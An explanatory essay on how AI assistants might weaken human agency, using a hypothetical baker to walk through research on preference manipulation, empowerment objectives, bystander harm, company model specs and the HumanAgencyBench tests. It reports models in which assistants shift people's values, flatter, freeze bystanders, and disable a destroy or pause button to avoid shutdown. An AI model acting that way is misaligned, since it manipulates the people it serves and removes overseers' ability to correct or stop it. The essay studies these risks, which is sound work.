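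Two variations tested possible remedies. When the AI knew only the person's starting values, the person still lost options, but the loss was smaller. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift the person's values preserved the options, though Mitelut and colleagues call this result trivial. They would prefer that designers score a machine's effect on people's agency separately from how well it serves people's goals.

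Mitelut and colleagues call the simulation a toy example, but they also call this type of result catastrophic for humanity's future, and the simulation does not support a claim that large. It assumes that suggesting an option makes a person value it more, which is much of what they set out to show. The simulated person never gets bored or suspicious, and a persistent person or an advertiser would have the same effect in this model as the program. Under their argument about approval, the program would narrow the options in order to do its job better, but in the simulation the narrowing is a side effect of the rule for nudging.

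The simulation makes it plausible that a weak but steady influence can outweigh much stronger, unsteady ones. It also illustrates how hard the loss would be to see. The simulated person earned significantly more reward with the AI than without it, presumably because the nudges had raised the value of the one option left. Anyone who measured only satisfaction would therefore have recorded an improvement.

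### Which Ruth should judge

A machine that plans ahead can also have a reason to change people, which Russell says is to make their preferences easier to satisfy. He thinks social media already shows this on a small scale. An algorithm that maximises clicks gets more of them if its users become more predictable, and people with extreme views tend to be more predictable. Forbidding machines to affect preferences would not work, because any useful machine changes a person's experience, and experience changes what people want.

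*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Most methods for training machines assume that a person has one fixed reward function. The paper's model lets the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the machine's actions can alter. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him produces a positive total from the third showing onwards.

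The same can happen to Ruth. As before, if she wants to work out the price herself, doing so is worth 9 units to her and being given it is worth 3. If she wants only the result, working it out is worth 6 and being given it is worth 10. Suppose she starts out wanting to do it herself, but would become permanently content to be given prices after the assistant had given her ten. The table compares two ways of handling her next 100 orders.

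| Who judges the 100 orders | Assistant gives every price | Assistant always stands back |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is at each order | 930 | 900 |
| Ruth as she was at the start | 300 | 900 |
| Ruth as she is at the end | 1,000 | 900 |

Measured by Ruth's preferences at each order, giving every price loses the assistant 6 units on each of the first ten orders and gains it 1 on each of the other 90. The total is therefore positive if the assistant looks more than 70 orders ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and one irreversible change. A machine that adds up people's satisfaction moment by moment will cause the change if people are on average better satisfied afterward and the machine looks far enough ahead.

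Making the machine plan less far ahead would stop it from converting Ruth, but would also make it ignore later harms. For example, a video service that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, even though users then learn to distrust its recommendations.

Letting Ruth judge at the end is worse. It favours giving every price for anything more than ten orders, because by then she no longer minds. This is a problem for the proposal that an assistant ask her in a year whether she was glad of its help. Carroll and colleagues see a similar weakness in training language models on people's judgements of finished replies, because a model may learn to win people over by flattery or hiding information.

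Judging by Ruth's initial preferences protects her pricing, but it can also trap her in preferences she no longer has, which Carroll and colleagues call *lock-in*. If the assistant had learned what she wanted in a year when she was content, it would keep giving her prices even if she later became curious about the work. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he was. Ruth might be similarly unhappy if, at 70 and tired of arithmetic, she had an assistant that still refused to help because of something she said at 40.

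Another option is to combine the judgements. Carroll and colleagues propose that a machine should act only in ways that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having the machine do nothing. The assistant could still order flour, if every Ruth would welcome that. But it could not give every price, because the original Ruth rates that at 300, against 900 for standing back. The rule would be just as strict if Ruth were already content but might one day want to do the pricing again, so her present wishes would count for very little. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, including one that follows how a person would have changed without the machine, and find that each either permits influence people might reject or can be too cautious to be useful.

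They also point out that the story behind the numbers affects which answer seems right. Suppose that instead of giving prices, the assistant plays Ruth opera, which she dislikes for ten evenings and then loves for life. The table would be the same, but many people would say the assistant had done her a favour, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a person has grown or given up.

These examples are invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the machine knows exactly what a person wants and how that would change, so better inference about Ruth would not remove the problem. The model does not let her directly rank the ways she might change. For example, she cannot specify that she is willing to be persuaded but not worn down. Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding such rankings could help capture personal autonomy.

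More recent theory has mostly left the problem aside. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient methods with guaranteed results for assistance games that a person and a machine play repeatedly. In the long run, the pair earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The person's preferences may differ in every round, but the sequence is fixed before play begins. Ruth may want to price cakes on Monday and not on Tuesday, but not because of anything the assistant did on Monday. The paper states this restriction and proves that learning without it has fundamental limits, at least when an opponent chooses each new preference to make the machine's task as hard as possible. The guarantee therefore does not cover Ruth, whose preferences drift in response to the assistant's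 help, though a result may be possible for gentler changes like hers, which no opponent chooses.

### Teaching people to want autonomy

Russell's cultural movement is meant to prevent situations like Ruth's, and he thinks machines may have to help find the right balance for each person. But teaching everyone to value autonomy is a way of engineering preferences on a global scale, and Russell urges "extreme caution" about that in the preceding chapter of his book, where he asks whether machines should help make people more altruistic and less envious.

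A machine that only added up satisfaction would not choose this direction anyway, at least with Ruth's figures, because the contented Ruth gets 10 units from each order and the independent one gets 9. Someone therefore has to decide that people ought to value independence, and could base that decision on what people want now. In the town of 100, everybody would be better off if everybody learned, so they might all agree to a campaign that made learning more attractive, just as Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. But Ulysses bound only himself, while the townspeople would also be shaping the wants of children who had not agreed. Parents who left their children to the assistants would be shaping those wants too.

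Whether the machines' help would defeat its purpose depends on how they gave it. Suppose Ruth's assistant quietly shows her stories about self-reliant bakers, praises her whenever she does a sum, and takes slightly longer to answer each week. After a year she wants to price her own cakes, and she gets good at it. She is certainly less enfeebled. But she doesn't know why she wants to do this, because the influence is as covert as the fox's, and the assistant could make her stop wanting it by the same means. She would pass Frankfurt's test, just as the contented Ruth did, but it is hard to say she has gained any autonomy.

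Now suppose the assistant tells her openly how her requests have changed over the years, and offers her a month of doing the pricing herself with help at hand. Afterwards she decides how to go on, and she may choose to be looked after. The assistant has still influenced her, but she knows about it and ends the month better able to disagree with it. Good teachers influence their pupils in this way, and a pupil who has learned enough mathematics can catch the teacher's mistakes. So a machine can influence a person without undermining her autonomy.

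One practical obstacle is that a company selling assistants has little reason to build one its customers learn to do without. A movement would also need teachers and schools. In another 80,000 Hours interview, David Duvenaud argues that investors will ask why anyone should keep paying to educate people when automated alternatives bring better returns. If education lost funding as a result, the institutions that might teach people to value learning would shrink when they were most needed.

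Russell has a gentler idea that avoids some of these difficulties. He calls a process *preference-neutral* if people expect it to improve their preferences without expecting it to push them in any particular direction. His examples include travel, debate and time alone to think, and he suggests giving every high-school student a few months in at least two other cultures. Most people could probably accept having their preferences formed this way, so the idea does well on Christman's test.

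But the movement Russell calls for aims to steer people away from enfeeblement, and people who had travelled, debated and thought hard might still conclude that they would rather be looked after. If the movement's supporters accepted that answer, they might fail to prevent enfeeblement, but if they treated it as a mistake to correct, they would be deciding for people what to want. The answer would at least carry more weight from people who had lived both with and without such care, but there will be fewer of them in each generation that grows up with an assistant.

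## Making human agency itself the objective

Relying on Ruth's opinion requires someone to decide whether to believe what she says before the help or what she says after it. Some researchers would avoid that choice by having machines protect what people are able to do, whatever they want. An assistant built this way would try to keep Ruth able to open a second shop, without estimating whether she wants one.

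### Actions that make a difference

The usual name for what such a machine protects is *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's own actions can determine what happens. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, trace it to a definition that Klyubin and colleagues published in 2005:

Empowerment = the largest possible value of MI(action; later state)

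MI stands for mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose Ruth can press any of four buttons, and each leads to a different future. Anyone who sees which future results can tell which button she pressed. Her empowerment is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one button from four. If all four buttons lead to the same future, her empowerment is 0. Unreliable buttons also lower it, so if she has two buttons and each brings about the other's result one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

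"Largest possible" means the maximum over every way she might choose among the buttons. Many later papers drop this condition and use the actions a person is expected to take. Under that version, a woman who always presses the same button has no empowerment, even though she could press another.

Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that empowerment could replace Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) used approximations of empowerment to build assistants that help a person without modelling her goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the appeal with two people locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. The person with the key has more empowerment, even if she never leaves.

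### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham object that information is not the same as being able to get what one wants. The 2005 measure also assumes that people use their options perfectly. Heitzig and Potham replace it with one based on goals, where a goal is any condition of the world that a person might want.

The first step is to ask, for each goal, how likely a person would be to reach it if she wanted it, given how she and the machine behave. This is her capability, C. It equals 1 if the goal is already met and 0 if she can't reach it. In between, it is her average capability one step later, reduced slightly for the delay:

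C(now) = γ × average C(next), with γ a little below 1

If delay doesn't matter, C is simply the probability that she would get there. The second step combines her capabilities for all the goals into a measure of her power:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, so that a choice between two certain results counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With four goals, a person who can bring about any of them at will has 2 bits, someone who gets the same one whatever she does has 0, and someone who gets one at random has −2.

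Suppose Ruth might want to open a second shop, keep the one she has, turn it into a café, or sell it. Each option would require a lot of pricing.

| Ruth's situation | Goals in reach | Chance of reaching each | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has kept her skill | 4 | 100% | 2.00 |
| Skill lost, assistant works 90% of the time | 4 | 90% | 1.70 |
| Skill lost, assistant works 99% of the time | 4 | 99% | 1.97 |
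| Skill lost, assistant never fails | 4 | 100% | 2.00 |
| Skill lost, assistant works 90% of the time but can do more | 8 | 90% | 2.70 |

The second row is log₂(4 × 0.9²), or log₂ 3.24. Without her skill, Ruth has 0.30 bits less when the assistant is unreliable, because she can't take over when it fails. With a perfect assistant she loses nothing, so this measure would not count Russell's cruise ship as a loss as long as it kept sailing. In the last row she is better off than if she had kept her skill, because four extra goals outweigh the unreliability. An assistant that maximised this number would choose the extra goals over her skill on her behalf.

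Describing the goals in more detail changes the result. Suppose "a café that Ruth planned herself" and "a café that the assistant planned" are separate goals, and likewise for the other three. With her skill she can reach all eight, which is 3 bits. Without it she can reach only the four that the assistant plans, which is 2 bits, even if the assistant never fails. The measure now includes the loss of her skill, just as a utility function did when it covered histories instead of end results. But it still counts only her ability to plan the café, so she has the full 3 bits even if she keeps her skill and never uses it.

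### How the list of goals can mislead

Unlike a ranking of menus by how many options they contain, the measure accounts for the mistakes people make when they have too much to choose from. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person is more likely to pick wrongly from a longer menu. If she would choose correctly between two options about 88% of the time, her score peaks at 1.1 bits with six options and falls to 0.6 bits with twenty. A machine that maximised the 2005 measure would instead offer her as many options as possible.

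But trivial goals still count as much as important ones, as they do when economists measure freedom by counting options. If Ruth decides about the second shop and chooses among three colours for her price list, she has six combinations. Six colours and no say over the shop would give her exactly the same power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that someone could distort or manipulate the measure by dividing some goals more finely than others. They suggest using every possible state of the world as a goal so that nobody has to write a list, but somebody still has to decide how finely the machine's model of the world divides up colours and shops.

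### Dependence and the off switch

Heitzig and Potham also add up Ruth's power over time, giving extra weight to periods when she has little. In the simplest version for one person, each period adds a penalty of 2^(−I), where I is the person's power in bits, and the machine tries to keep these penalties low. A period at 3 bits adds 1/8, one at 2 bits adds 1/4, and one at 0 bits adds 1.

Suppose a very capable assistant could put eight goals within Ruth's reach (3 bits), but if it ever disappeared, she could only sell the shop (0 bits). If she kept her skill, she would have 2 bits with or without the assistant. Ignoring any plans that the disappearance would interrupt, keeping her skill is better only if the assistant predicts that it will be missing for more than a seventh of the future. An assistant that predicts it will always be available would therefore make her dependent on it.

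Heitzig and Potham suggest making the machine assume that it could stop working, or even turn against people, at some small rate. This is sensible, but whether it protects Ruth depends on the rate, and a realistic rate for a good product may be far below the one-in-seven threshold. Penalising bad periods more heavily would also help. With a penalty of 2^(−2I), the threshold falls to about 5%.

Dependence also gives such a machine a reason to resist being switched off. In one of their models, a person can pause the robot or destroy it, and the robot can disable either button. It usually disables only the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently take away the power it gives her. In a simulation, a person had 100 bits of power with the robot and 90 without it, which means the robot multiplied the goals she could reach about a thousandfold. The robot left the pause button working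 only if it expected her to press it less than about one time in eleven. By their approximation, doubling her dependence would roughly halve that limit.

This is close to the behaviour Russell's design was supposed to prevent. A machine that protects Ruth's power treats her attempt to switch it off as a threat to that power rather than as evidence of a mistake, and the threat grows as she depends more on the machine. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether refusing to be destroyed would be undesirable, since the machine refuses only when doing so increases human power by their measure. But people may want an off switch because that measure could be wrong.

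Their paper is theoretical. They prove results about several small models like this one and plan to test the approach in later work. They also expect that such a machine would teach people useful skills, though they call this an intuition.

### Everyone else in the room

An assistant that gives Ruth more options may take them from someone else. If it reserves every early delivery slot at the mill in case she wants one, the café down the road can't get one. Yang and colleagues tested whether assistants would reduce other people's options in this way without anyone intending it.

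Their experiments used simulated five-by-five grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. A "user" and a "bystander" each tried to reach a target square, and whoever got there received a point and a new target. The assistant learned by trial and error to help only the user. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. In 100 worlds for each of four levels of ability, the researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

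| What the assistant can do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% of worlds | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The most striking result, the 96%, came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps and did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. An assistant that maximised empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to prevent those movements.

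The lower figures are harder to interpret. The paper counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant that helped and hindered bystanders equally often would still score about 50%. The comparison with random behaviour may also explain part of the 27%. An assistant that acts at random presumably freezes the bystander some of the time, so one that merely refrained from doing so would look considerate.

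The recorded episodes are clearer evidence that an assistant can cause harm without intending to. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target, could not pull them back, and stood on the target for the rest of the episode. In another, a box had trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no use for that corner.

Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 worlds where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also made the user earn significantly fewer points. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much weight each person should get, and an assistant would also have to know what every bystander was able to do.

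Heitzig and Potham do propose a way of weighing people against one another, which is to combine their individual powers into a total that favours the weakest:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

If ξ is 1 and Ruth and the café owner have 1 bit each, P is 0. Taking away the café owner's last bit makes P negative, no matter how much power Ruth gains. With ξ = 3, raising the power of seven other people without limit could not make up for that loss. This protects bystanders very strongly, and Heitzig and Potham grant that it may seem extreme. It would also be hard to apply to a product that Ruth pays for and the café owner does not.

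### A rival to preferences, or a very general preference

Most people would like to stay able to reach many goals, if only because they don't know what they will want later. Protecting their power could therefore be a way of satisfying that one preference while ignoring the rest. The formula partly supports this reading. If ζ were 1, a machine that maximised Ruth's power would maximise the sum of her chances of reaching each goal. An assistance-game machine, which serves her preferences, would do the same if it had learned nothing about her and thought she was equally likely to have any of the goals.

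A machine that doesn't learn what people want has advantages for someone like Ruth. However often she asks for help in the evenings, it won't conclude that she doesn't want to do her own pricing. Unlike the machines in Carroll and colleagues' examples, it also has no incentive to change her goal, because doing so wouldn't alter her chances of reaching each possible goal.

It may even handle the lock on her pricing function rather well. Suppose Ruth has one of two goals, which are to price a cake herself or to have the price without doing the work. As before, without a lock she succeeds at the first 40% of the time and at the second 90% of the time. With ζ = 2, the assistant compares these arrangements:

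| Arrangement | Chance of pricing it herself, if she wants to | Chance of getting the price, if she wants that | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 40% | 90% | −0.04 |
| Lock imposed on her | 100% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Lock she may choose in the morning | 100% | 90% | 0.86 |

Offering her the lock is much better than imposing it, and the assistant can work this out without knowing which kind of person she is. But the calculation assumes that she foresees her evening weakness and that the assistant correctly models how she behaves when tired. Heitzig and Potham's machine can work without knowing her goals, but it needs a model of how she would act for each goal she might have. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate wants from weaknesses is therefore still a problem for it.

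Such an assistant would also have to be useful. Heitzig and Potham argue that a machine can help people without forming beliefs about their goals, by committing itself to follow instructions. Ruth can reach more goals if she knows that an order for flour will produce flour. The machine would sometimes ask for confirmation first. In one of their examples, where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, it asks once before acting. But asking only catches slips. At nine at night Ruth would confirm that she wanted the price, and the machine would again be acting on requests she makes when tired.

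They also describe a compromise, in which the machine gives more weight to goals it comes to think she has. The faster it learns, the more it resembles an ordinary assistant. The compromise would stop it from giving the colours on the price list as much attention as the second shop, but would bring back the risk that it learns the wrong goals from how she spends her evenings.

Protecting people's power conflicts with serving their preferences in the case of Ruth's cousin Tom, who is glad to let a machine decide for him. A machine that serves preferences would let him defer to it if it inferred that he meant it, while a machine that protects power would keep trying to widen his choices. The second machine would also count a nun's vow of obedience as a loss if the vow closed off other lives to her. For people who want to keep their options open, the measure of power stands in for a preference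 they already have, but applying it to Tom requires another argument, such as Nussbaum's about capabilities.

### What developers ask of their models

Companies that sell assistants do not train them to maximise anything like these formulas, but some have written rules about agency. On 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the document in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave. The document now lists human agency as one of five main values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, so agency is one consideration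 within a design that mainly serves what people want.

The new text also warns against paternalism, saying that a model undermines agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, and may help her think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Under this rule, Ruth's assistant could remind her at nine at night that she had hoped to stay in practice, but it would give her the price if she still wanted it.

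The document also covers a user who has told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a lava cake, the model checks with her first, and if she says she wants it despite her earlier instruction, the model orders it. Ruth could lift a restriction like this just by mentioning it. Thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making the restriction a nuisance to override.

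Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude deals with reliance more directly. It accepts that people may depend on Claude for work they don't want to learn, such as writing code, if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who has said she wants to improve her own abilities would not. The constitution also tells Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance for its own sake. This would have helped Ruth in her first year, when on reflection she wanted to do her own pricing. But after a year of help she endorses the reliance, so it would pass the constitution's test.

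These documents describe what the companies want. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect its new rules.

### How assistants behaved in tests

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurements of how well language models support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future by acting in her environment. The researchers tested 25 models for six behaviours that they expect to support agency. One AI model wrote thousands of candidate questions from imaginary users, and the researchers kept a varied 500 for each behaviour. Another AI model marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for specified faults.

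| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, when it conflicts with money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim that the user did not ask about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user, who has asked the model to make it | 39.2% |
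| Encourage learning | Guides a student who has asked not to be told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |

The learning test is the closest to Ruth's problem. In one example, a statistics student asks for help understanding why a measure of fit keeps falling, without being told the reason directly. A model that suggested adding random variables to a small dataset and watching what happened scored ten, while one that explained the reason scored zero. The models typically worked through the problem step by step and then gave the answer. The students had said they wanted to do the thinking themselves, so the models were failing to serve a preference the users had plainly stated.

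The test on important decisions differs because the user asks the model to decide and gives reasons, such as stress. A model can score well only by resisting the request. Sturgeon and colleagues think one short exchange is a poor basis for quitting a job, which seems right, but a model that simply served Tom's stated wishes would score badly. The six scores therefore mix respect for what people want with resistance to it, so their average would not mean very much. Sturgeon and colleagues say nobody should treat the benchmark as a leaderboard or a score to maximise.

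Scores on these tests varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models were the most willing to leave important decisions to the user, averaging 59.5%, compared with 17.8% for those of xAI, the company behind Grok. But Anthropic's models were also the most inclined to argue with users about unusual values. They had the lowest average for respecting such values, at 25.1%, while Meta's had the highest, at 56.2%.

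Scores for maintaining social boundaries also fell sharply between versions, from around 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models. This suggests that agency support depends on how a company trains each model and does not simply improve as models become more capable. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so its results cannot show whether OpenAI's 2026 rules have made a difference.

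To check the automated marking, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. The AI marker's scores agreed moderately well with their average rating, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people's ratings agreed less well with the average of the others, at 0.32. The automated marking is therefore reasonably consistent with human judgement, but people disagree about what supports agency.

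A larger gap is that every test is a single question and reply, in English, with an invented user. An assistant could leave the decision about a second shop to Ruth every time she asked, while taking over so much of the bakery that she no longer knew enough to decide. Sturgeon and colleagues call for tests that cover many sessions with the same user, and for randomised trials, for example in education, to find out whether the behaviours they scored leave people more capable.
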